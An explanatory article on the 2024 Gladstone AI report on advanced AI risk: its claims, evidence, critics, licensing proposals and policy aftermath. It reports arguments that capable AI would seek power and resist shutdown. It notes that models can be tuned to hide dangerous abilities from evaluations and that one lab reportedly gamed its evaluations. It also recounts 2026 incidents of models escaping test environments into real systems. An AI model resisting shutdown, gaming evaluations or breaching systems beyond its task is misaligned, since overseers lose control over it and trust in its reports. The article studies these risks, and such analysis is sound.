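# "Extinction-level threat": the 2024 Gladstone AI report for the US State Department, its recommendations and its reception

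## What was the report, and what does "extinction-level threat" mean in it?

The phrase "extinction-level threat" comes from a 2024 report on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that Gladstone AI, a four-person consulting firm, wrote for the US State Department. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), argued that the race to build more capable AI systems was creating dangers comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and set out a plan for the US government to contain them. When it came out on 11 March 2024, news stories led with its warning that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

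### The authors and the contract

The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris founded an AI company in 2016, and Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator, backed one of their ventures. They told VentureBeat that their doubts began in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. After GPT-3 came out a year later, they became convinced that models improve as they grow and that this trend was already well under way. They left their company and started briefing officials.

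According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the Harris brothers began briefing US officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that would take the problem on, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official and the report's third author, who was then Gladstone's chief executive.

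In October 2022 the Bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Time, citing public records, dates the commission to November 2022, but an announcement apparently written by Gladstone, and reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October. Both dates would fit if the Bureau invited bids in October and awarded the contract in November. The department did not respond when Time asked what it had decided about the list.

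The work came in more than one part. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), submitted on 3 November 2023, laid out the technical case. Its cover page describes the funding as a grant. The action plan followed on 26 February 2024 and ran to 247 pages by Time's count. Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke to more than two hundred people for it. Edouard Harris was its lead author, and by the day of publication Beall had left the firm to start a political committee.

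The State Department commissioned the report, but a notice on the first page states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the US government. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan's article for CNN, reports that a State Department official confirmed the commission and stressed the same point. The warning of an extinction-level threat therefore comes from the authors, not from the department that paid for the report or from the US government.

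### The terms behind the claim

Harris and colleagues were most worried about AI systems that did not exist in March 2024. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can outperform humans "across all economic and strategically relevant domains", for example by producing long-term plans likely to work in the real world. The glossary of their 2023 survey is a little looser, requiring only "a broad range" of domains. It adds that an AGI may be able to get round the controls that its developers or other institutions place on it, so the definition already includes part of the danger. A frontier lab is an organisation that builds cutting-edge general-purpose AI and either aims at AGI or could plausibly reach it. Harris and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and write that all the frontier labs had said they intended or expected to reach AGI by the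 end of the decade or sooner.

A lab trains a model by running an enormous calculation over text and other data. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In the survey, Harris and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading systems grows about fourfold each year, and they treat this growth as the main cause of the recent progress. Training produces a very long list of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and retrain it, and Harris and colleagues estimate that retraining a model for a dangerous purpose costs hundreds of dollars. They therefore worry about the theft of weights from a lab and about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

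Both documents focus on two kinds of danger, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. The survey's examples include an AI system that designs a biological or chemical attack and one that crashes the North American electrical grid in response to a typed command. Loss of control occurs when an AI system becomes so capable that it escapes human efforts to contain its impact, which can happen without a malicious user.

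The report traces loss of control to a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match what people want. It argues that developers cannot specify a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it, or ensure that training instils the goal they specified. A system with a slightly wrong goal would be better able to achieve it with more resources, and less able to if somebody switched it off. By this argument, a capable enough system will gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, even without any hostility to people.

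### Where the phrase stands

Gladstone's thirteen-page public executive summary does not contain the phrase "extinction-level threat". Jeremie Harris and colleagues mention extinction there only once in their own words, in a footnote that defines "catastrophic risks" as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Harris, singled out the footnote as "particularly worrying". But the definition covers a wide range of events, from a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure to the death of everyone on Earth, so calling a risk catastrophic does not specify where in that range it falls.

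The phrase comes from the full report, and its wording is familiar through the people who have quoted it. They agree on the core phrase but differ on the words around it. Time writes that AI could, in the worst case, "cause" the threat, but both the verb and the condition are outside its quotation marks. Egan puts "pose" inside the quotation marks and "in a worst case" outside. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), whose reporter reviewed the full document, gives another condition, that AI "remains unregulated". The longest quotation is in *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, sets out its case. It quotes the report as saying that loss of control of general AI systems "could pose an extinction-level threat to ...".

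"In the worst case" is therefore the journalists' interpretation. It is a fair one, since the authors' list of what makes the problem hard begins with the extreme severity of "worst case outcomes". A more important difference is what the sentence is about. If MIRI has the context right, it is about AI systems that escape human control, not bioweapons or cyberattacks. Time and CNN apply it generally to AI or to the most advanced AI.

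### What the words commit the authors to

"Could" expresses a possibility. Refuting it would require showing that the thing cannot happen or is too unlikely to matter, and no number of years without a catastrophe would show that. "Threat" weakens the claim further, because a system that poses a threat to the species is one that might destroy it. "Could pose a threat" therefore means that such systems may come to exist and, if they do, may do the harm. "Extinction-level" describes the size of the harm but not its likelihood.

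The line about extinction uses only "could", which is weaker than Gladstone's wording elsewhere. In the 2023 survey, Gladstone judged it "very likely" that within three years AI systems would show at least some of three abilities: carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design bioweapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. It also wrote that AI would "plausibly" introduce risks on the level of weapons of mass destruction within four years. When Jeremie Harris summed up the findings for GZERO Media, he said "we can't be certain" before describing effects on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

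Still, the argument behind that "could" includes some strong claims. Harris and colleagues call it "quite plausible" that developers will build dangerously powerful AI this decade, and report that executives and researchers at the top labs considered it plausible in 2023 that AGI would arrive within five years. They write that the default course of the technology "likely leads to alignment failure", and that beyond some unknown level of capability such systems will seek power by default. They add that a system that gathers resources without limit and resists correction will "necessarily" cause large-scale physical destruction if people leave it to operate. A reader who accepts all of this would consider such destruction much more than a bare possibility. But large-scale destruction is short of extinction, and Harris and colleagues give no probability for any of the steps. Words like "plausible"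 and "likely" are too vague to show how probable the whole argument is. If it has four steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before, the overall probability is about 6 per cent; at 90 per cent a step, it is about 66 per cent.

A worst case describes the bad end of the range of possible outcomes but, unlike a forecast, doesn't say how likely that end is. People also use the term for different outcomes. Jeremie Harris told Time that "one of the worst-case scenarios" was a catastrophe that shuts down AI research for everybody and deprives the world of AI's benefits, which implies that at least some people survive.

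Planners use worst cases to decide how much protection to build in, and Harris and colleagues use theirs the same way. They argue that a plan to deal with the risks needs "a wide margin of safety" because the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible. That is reasonable, but it does not settle how wide the margin should be. They also warn that excessive regulation may harm innovation and competitiveness. Weighing that harm against a possible extinction requires at least a rough idea of how probable the extinction is, and they write in the summary that "the timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain."

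Other people make the kind of claim that the phrase is often taken for. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, gave an event, a probability and a deadline when he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades at 10 per cent, as Egan noted in 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 per cent still seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Insiders call such a figure a p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess that nobody can determine scientifically. Some who give one mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. MIRI goes further than Hinton and expects extinction as the default outcome unless governments step in. It lists Gladstone's warning among the signs of widespread concern, although Gladstone's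 "could" is not a conditional forecast like MIRI's.

The full report includes private estimates from staff at frontier labs, who put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. These are not necessarily odds of extinction, because an event can fit that description and leave nearly everyone alive. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, a long and mostly sympathetic commentary, wrote that the numbers would be "crazy high" as odds of an existential disaster in a single year, but that the low end was believable for a merely catastrophic one.

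### The statement of May 2023

AI companies had used the language of extinction before March 2024. In May 2023 heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a public statement with Hinton and dozens of other researchers and industry figures. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. (Egan dates the statement to June, but the press covered it on 30 May.) Harris and colleagues cite two of those press reports, from Time and Fortune, to support their remark that executives and staff at frontier labs "have publicly acknowledged these dangers".

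"Risk of extinction" and "extinction-level threat" are close in meaning, and neither comes with a probability or a date. The statement is a single sentence about priorities, which people could sign while disagreeing about how the disaster would happen, how soon, and what governments should do. The Gladstone report took a position on all three. It described two routes to catastrophe, took seriously the labs' own talk of AGI within the decade, and proposed binding rules. The signatures show that leading figures in the industry thought the danger worth putting beside nuclear war, but they don't show that the signatories accepted Gladstone's account of the danger, let alone its proposed remedies.

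## What evidence did the report give, and how strong was it?

The report supports its claim of an extinction-level threat mainly with a theoretical argument about AI systems that did not exist in 2024. The interviews instead concern how well the labs were guarding against dangers that many of their own staff took seriously.

### The argument

The argument about weaponization relies least on theory, because people who want to cause mass harm already exist and many of them lack the skill. The report argues that AI could supply that skill or, in a passage quoted by Time, "even execute" the attack. VentureBeat gives one of the report's examples, a system that independently finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. In March 2024 no AI system could carry out such attacks from start to finish, so the report was extrapolating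 from early signs of progress.

They could be wrong about the pace. They could also be wrong about the balance between attack and defence, because defenders can use the same tools. Joel Meyer, who led the creation of the first AI task force at the US Department of Homeland Security, made that point about defenders in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*. He said AI can monitor networks for intruders and patch flaws faster than people can.

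The argument about loss of control requires readers to accept more. According to a sentence VentureBeat quotes from the full report, a misaligned AGI is dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". Whatever its goal, the best ways of reaching it probably involve gaining power. Harris and colleagues cite *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which proves a version of this intuition mathematically.

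In a toy example, an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, after which nothing changes. The other leads to a room with three doors, each with a different lasting outcome behind it. If all four outcomes are given random values by the same rule, each is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is therefore behind a door in three cases out of four, and in those cases an agent that plans perfectly will avoid shutdown. With 99 doors, it would do so in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a family of mathematical problems that researchers use to model an agent acting over time. When the problem has the right symmetries, most possible goals make it optimal to keep more options open.

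The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly, but training produces systems that choose imperfectly. It also counts over all possible goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. "Power" in the paper means having options, which is far less than taking over a planet. Concluding from the theorem that AGI would be dangerous also requires assuming that training will produce systems that pursue some goal consistently, that the goal will be bad, and that the systems will be capable enough to overcome human resistance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a closely related argument and judges it "suggestive but not watertight", which seems about right for Gladstone's version too.

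The report acknowledges, in a passage quoted by TheStreet, that "there is no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI will behave dangerously. It adds that there is no such evidence that an AGI will behave safely either, and that it relies on theory guided by experiments on weaker systems, a method with "significant limitations". Jeremie Harris sounded more confident when he told Egan that a growing body of evidence, including research from the top AI conferences, suggests that AI systems could become uncontrollable above some threshold of capability. The two statements can both be true, since experiments on weak systems are indirect evidence about strong ones. But TheStreet's reporter, who read the whole document, found that it refers to supporting evidence without exploring it, so readers cannot judge how much that evidence shows.

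The rest of the argument concerns competition. The first company to build AGI will probably take most of the economic reward, so each lab has an immediate reason to scale up its systems and little immediate reason to pay for safety or security measures that earn nothing. In a passage Time quotes, the authors acknowledge that some labs pay for them anyway "out of genuine concern". Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the pressure also affected hiring, with labs increasingly taking on people who cared more about capabilities than about risks. Competition makes the other dangers more likely, because a lab in a hurry may skimp on containing its own systems, and a lab with poor security may have its model weights stolen and weaponized.

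In the report's argument, only loss of control leads to extinction. *The Problem* uses the phrase "extinction-level threat" in that context, and Egan reports that Gladstone sees AGI as the main driver of catastrophic risk from loss of control. The report compares weaponized AI to weapons of mass destruction, which can kill enormous numbers of people without threatening the species. An engineered pandemic might go further, and the report's definition of catastrophic risk allows for that. But most human attackers want something from the world after the attack, and few want everybody dead. An AI system that treated people as an obstacle to its goal would have no such reason to stop short of killing everyone. The better-supported steps in the argument therefore lead to lesser disasters, and the claim about extinction depends on the most speculative step.

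### The interviews

Gladstone AI consulted about two hundred people, only some of whom were lab employees. Harris and colleagues also list officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, and experts in security and computing. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that they had sought out every main group with informed opinions, including people sceptical of AI risk. They also held workshops at which officials and specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis. This is a serious process for a four-person firm, but it lacks a tally of who said what.

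Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024), a companion to Time's exclusive, is the main public account of what lab staff told Gladstone. It names neither the staff nor their labs. One person worried that their lab took a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said that their lab expected AGI soon but had too few measures to keep one from escaping control. Many technical staff privately thought their labs' security could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker, and Gladstone concluded that such attempts would probably succeed "if they have not already". Mowshowitz found this odd, since no stolen weights of a major model had turned up in public. He guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

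Another source, whom the report describes as an expert with direct knowledge of one lab, judged that the lab was gaming its safety evaluations, the tests that check a model for dangerous abilities. According to Perrigo, the report explains that a developer who knows the questions in advance can tune a model to pass. It is also easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove it. Evaluations can therefore reveal a dangerous ability but can never confirm that a model lacks one. This limit exists whether or not the anecdote is true, and it matters for the rest of the argument because labs use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release.

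These accounts come from people well placed to know how their labs worked in 2023, and Gladstone probably had to offer anonymity to get them. Jeremie Harris said many of the informants thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. But outsiders could not check the stories, and people with a grievance had more reason to talk. Harris described the project to Perrigo as a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. Such a project was likely to attract people who were already worried. Harris also observed that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. That may be because knowledge made them worried or because worried people chose to study the risks, and the interviews do not show which. The accounts describe haste and weak security,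 not a system that tried to take power, so they support the step about competition far more than the one about loss of control.

### The 4 to 20 per cent estimates

The most quotable numbers, the 4 to 20 per cent odds of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, came from a very small poll of lab staff. Gladstone AI warned that these were informal guesses and probably quite biased, Egan reports. One of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that only "5-10" people had answered, according to TheStreet. In the same post, he called the 20 per cent figure somewhat anomalous, but added that the people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers in every case.

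With so few answers, the range reflects the views of two individuals and can't show what lab staff in general believed. The question was also loosely worded. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count as a global and irreversible effect, so respondents could have had anything from that to a pandemic in mind. The absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 does little to settle whether the estimates were right, because someone who gave a 20 per cent chance of one also gave an 80 per cent chance of none.

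In a larger survey, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Spread evenly over the five years, that is a little over 4 per cent a year, close to the bottom of Gladstone's range. The comparison is loose, because an AI system could gain a dangerous capability without anyone using it, but it suggests that the lower answers Gladstone received were not unusual among experts.

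The figures for extinction itself come from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that the figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These figures are also guesses, but they come from many more people.

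Forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters thought a global AI-related catastrophe was roughly five times as likely if capabilities progress rapidly rather than slowly. They most often expected a major AI-driven harm to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate weaponization by people.

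### The critics and the replies

Mowshowitz accepted most of Gladstone's picture but thought the report failed to make a case that would persuade an informed sceptic. Out of some two hundred conversations, it presents three insiders' accounts of labs that lacked safeguards against loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people, each describing their biggest worry. If the other 197 thought things were fine, three would not be so bad. One account concerned a lab that tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring and no controls. Mowshowitz thought this a terrible practice but allowed that the danger at the time was probably minimal. He wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their lab unprepared. The objection is a good one, because Gladstone could have withheld names to protect anonymity and still published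 a simple count.

Mowshowitz also thought the report understated the danger by treating loss of control as the result of failed alignment. In his view, even if AI systems were well aligned, people might deliberately hand them more and more power, because those who delegate to a fast and capable system will outcompete those who do not.

The report cites two researchers who rate existential risk from AI very low: Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google's deep learning team. Its immediate reply is that many other mainstream researchers disagree. As Mowshowitz noted, this sets one group of authorities against another and gives an undecided reader no reason to favor either.

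LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. The power-seeking argument does not depend on such a drive, because power is useful for almost any goal. But it applies only to systems that pursue their goals single-mindedly, and LeCun expects engineers to be able to build in limits. The main disagreement is over whether they can, and neither the theorem nor the interviews settle it.

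David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". Bader took the national security risks seriously and liked the idea of securing the AI supply chain, but thought AGI was a long way off because the models of 2024 invented facts and showed bias. If Bader is right, there is more time to prepare, but the argument about what an AGI would do is unaffected. Gladstone AI replied that the labs and their engineers expected AGI much sooner and were in the best position to know. It admitted that AI companies "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities", which weakens the reply.

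Meyer called the risk of human extinction "quite alarmist" in the interview with Nextgov, but agreed that malicious uses posed real dangers and that future systems would be enormously powerful. Meyer did not explain why the extinction risk was alarmist if those two claims were true.

Edouard Harris told Perrigo that staff at frontier labs, interviewed for the report, had compared their work to Russian roulette, in which players survive one pull of the trigger and so pull it again. Harris used the comparison to answer people who point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. It assumes that the gun is loaded, which sceptics dispute, but it is right on the narrower point that a run of harmless weak models is little evidence that a much stronger one will be harmless.

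### Evidence from 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Axios reports that in one case an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

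In these incidents, AI systems broke into real computers that no one had directed them to target, which confirms part of the extrapolation about weaponization. The break-ins were still far less serious than crippling a power grid, one of Gladstone's examples. They also have no bearing on biological weapons, the form of weaponization that could kill the most people.

The incidents look even more like what Gladstone's informant feared about containment. However, they do not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires a system to escape all human efforts to contain it, because the companies could still halt the work. The models' motive is also uncertain. Fortune notes that they were undergoing tests of their hacking ability, so they may have carried an assigned task past its limits rather than pursued power more widely. Still, these failures give the labs little reason to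 trust their containment against a model that people cannot stop.

Newer evidence on competition mostly favours Gladstone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment in which seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. Existential safety was the industry's weakest category. According to the assessment, the companies have some provisions against loss of control, but these are inadequate to contain a sufficiently capable system. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and four of the companies did not answer its questions, so the grades are not a neutral audit.

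Lab employees now say under their own names much of what Gladstone's sources said anonymously. Fortune reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, says that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He adds that more senior employees are generally more concerned, a pattern that also appeared in Gladstone's small poll. Fortune also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

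It is now hard to dismiss the people who spoke to Gladstone as a handful of malcontents, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction. People can sign a letter about the pace of AI development without holding any particular estimate of that risk, and developers who sincerely believe in it are judging systems that nobody has yet built.

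## What did the report recommend, and what became of it?

Harris and colleagues arranged their recommendations in a deliberate sequence of five lines of effort. Temporary safeguards would come first, to give the government time to build up its expertise. Congress would then create a permanent licensing system, and diplomats would extend it to other countries. The authors addressed the first line of effort to the executive branch, the fourth to Congress, and the other three to "the U.S. government" in general.

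### The five lines of effort

The first line of effort covers the next one to three years, because the authors feared that AI would advance faster than ordinary policymaking could respond. It would create an AI Observatory to follow the most advanced systems, and an interagency task force to oversee mandatory safeguards for developers, called "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards. A president can order much of this, but may lack the authority to make the safeguards mandatory. According to Mowshowitz, the full plan lists four laws that might provide that authority, including the Defense Production Act, with the caveat that they might not apply. If they didn't, the government would ask labs and cloud companies to cooperate voluntarily. Mowshowitz thought the big labs would never agree to pause at 10²⁶ FLOP without much stronger evidence of danger.

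The same line of effort includes controls on the supply chain, above all on high-end chips. According to Time, the report argues that regulating the spread of these chips may be the most important measure for long-term global safety from AI. It suggests granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that can reveal a large training run. It also warns that excessive regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and leave the United States without influence over the supply chain.

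The second line of effort would improve preparedness through working groups, training for officials, contingency plans, and an agreed list of warning signs of an AI incident. The third would pay for safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on an AGI, and would produce safety and security standards. According to Mowshowitz, some of the research would be public and use open models, some would need access to the labs' private models in secure facilities, and some would be classified. Agencies could begin most of this on their own, but Congress would have to provide any large new budget. Few people objected to these two parts. Mowshowitz's main worry was that government money would arrive late and go to the wrong projects.

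The fourth line of effort would require new laws. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) with the power to make rules and license the development and deployment of AI. Developers would also have a civil duty of care to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's, and guard their model weights. Mowshowitz read this as close to strict liability, which makes developers liable for harm however careful they were, although they could avoid this by opting into the tighter licensing rules. The worst violations would carry criminal penalties. In an emergency, the government could suspend a licence, order a company to switch off particular AI abilities, or halt development generally. Companies could sue for their losses if the government failed to justify the order afterwards. Mowshowitz disliked the phrase "emergency powers" but wanted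 the government to have something like them.

The fifth recommendation would write the safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply chain. In Mowshowitz's account, the goal is a treaty that applies the domestic limits everywhere, backed by reports from cloud providers and tracking built into the hardware. The report does not propose deeper monitoring, on the grounds that it would push countries to build their own supply chains. The executive branch can negotiate such a treaty, but ratifying it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

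### The licensing tiers

The most controversial part of the plan was a system of tiers based on training compute. The table shows the example thresholds as Mowshowitz reported them, alongside the higher thresholds he would have chosen.

| Tier | Gladstone's example | Main consequence, as Mowshowitz read it | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | from 10²³ FLOP | The developer must check the model's score on a standard test | from 10²⁴ |
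| 3 | from 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must protect the weights and may not publish them | from 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | from 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody may train the model | from 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would place the best-known model of the day in the tier that no one would be allowed to build. Mowshowitz supported licensing but thought it unreasonable to move backwards from existing models without much stronger evidence. He thought even a leak of GPT-3.5, which fell in the middle of Tier 3, would not have been a big deal.

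Time describes a milder example, in which the agency sets the ban just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The two accounts conflict if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. They could describe the same threshold if Gladstone placed GPT-4 slightly below 10²⁵, but that is only a guess, since OpenAI never published the real figure.

Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz online that every number was an illustration, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds. He expected any specific figure to go out of date while people were still reading the plan. He said the same correction applied to most of the commentary by Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI. Harris also praised Time for presenting its threshold as an example, but did not say whether the level Time gave was correct.

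Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted the mistake. He added that people will treat such numbers as proposals despite any disclaimers, so authors should pick examples they would want. This seems right, because a ban "above a certain threshold" might affect nobody or the whole industry, and readers can't judge its effects without a number.

### How a breakout timeline works

Gladstone based its thresholds on how much time the government would need to react. An AI breakout timeline is how long an actor would take to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. Regulators would decide how much warning they need, then set limits that keep the breakout timeline at least that long. The limits in Gladstone's example aimed to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

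A simplified calculation illustrates this, using public figures rather than Gladstone's own assumptions. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so a cluster of chips must average about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second to complete 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in early 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, it needs roughly 1,100 chips. With ten times as many chips, it would take under two months.

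If researchers found a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the same 1,100 chips would need only nine months. A second such improvement would cut that to four and a half. To keep its 18 months of warning, the regulator would have to halve the number of chips it allows after each improvement.

Fixed tiers have the same weakness. If efficiency doubled twice, a model as capable as GPT-4 would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and would drop from the banned tier into Tier 3. After five doublings it would be in Tier 2, and after eight it would fall below every threshold in the table. A ban might even speed this up by giving labs that can't use more compute a strong reason to improve efficiency.

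Gladstone acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Time, that it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. It suggested that FAISA explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. A less drastic remedy is to keep changing the thresholds. FAISA could raise them as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower them if existing models turned out to be dangerous. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends a similar approach in comments on a Californian policy report. It calls compute an excellent first filter for deciding which models to regulate, but suggests also testing what the models can do and updating the definitions regularly. With such updates, compute thresholds are useful for a few years at a time, but a plan like Gladstone's then depends on an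 agency that can keep tightening its rules against the industry's wishes.

### The other objections

Harris and colleagues responded to the objection that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. They argued that most American AI companies would never reach the thresholds. Those that did would lose some speed, but Harris and colleagues considered this acceptable if the speed came from ignoring a risk of catastrophe. They also argued that better security would help the United States compete, because a foreign rival that steals the weights gets the benefit of American research. Mowshowitz agreed in principle but thought that the argument depended on the thresholds. At the example levels, he expected serious harm to American competitiveness, with developers leaving mostly for Britain and other friendly countries rather than for China.

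The proposal to outlaw open weights troubled even its authors. Edouard Harris told Time that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. They settled on the proposal because a release is permanent, so nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous after somebody retrains it. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Harris said that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous a person could make an open model. He presented the restrictions as a temporary measure until somebody did, so that open releases could continue safely.

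Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sympathised with the concern but asked Time whether the open-source community would just "move to Europe". The plan addresses this with the treaty in its fifth line of effort, but that would take years to negotiate, and a model released in the meantime would be available everywhere. Brooks objects to the restriction itself. According to the summary of his 2025 essay on AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks* page, keeping the best models behind paywalls because of "speculative risks" could create a "new form of digital feudalism". He is worried about who holds power over the technology, whereas the Harris brothers are worried about mistakes that nobody can reverse. Showing that most open models do no harm would not answer the brothers, since one sufficiently dangerous release would be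 such a mistake.

Mowshowitz also asked why China would sign a treaty that froze AI development while the United States and its allies controlled the chips. He found no discussion of what China would get in return. The supply-chain regime is a partial answer, because it doesn't need China's consent and most of the important suppliers are in allied countries. But it works only if the allies can cut off China's supply and China can't make good enough chips itself, and Mowshowitz doubted both. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a strict limit that binds only one side would hold that side back without giving it the intended safety.

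### US policy since the plan

Allen told Time in March 2024 that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above some level of compute. He noted that existing policy used thresholds to trigger transparency and other requirements, never to forbid training, and he expected that to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". President Biden's October 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

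Even that requirement ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The administration also took the opposite position to Gladstone's on open weights. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls for a supportive environment for open models.

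Yet the Action Plan shares much with Gladstone's less coercive proposals. It backs research on understanding and controlling AI systems. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it also calls for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, standards for responding to AI incidents, chips that can verify their location, and export controls coordinated with allies. These measures resemble parts of the first, second, third and fifth lines of effort. This does not show that Gladstone influenced the plan, since many other groups had recommended similar things and the White House could also draw on more than 10,000 public comments.

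Progress on these measures has been uneven. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had published evaluations of several Chinese models. The administration had made no major changes to the chip export controls it inherited from Biden.

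In 2026 Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. In June, according to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. The restriction was binding, but it limited who could use the model, not whether Anthropic could train it.

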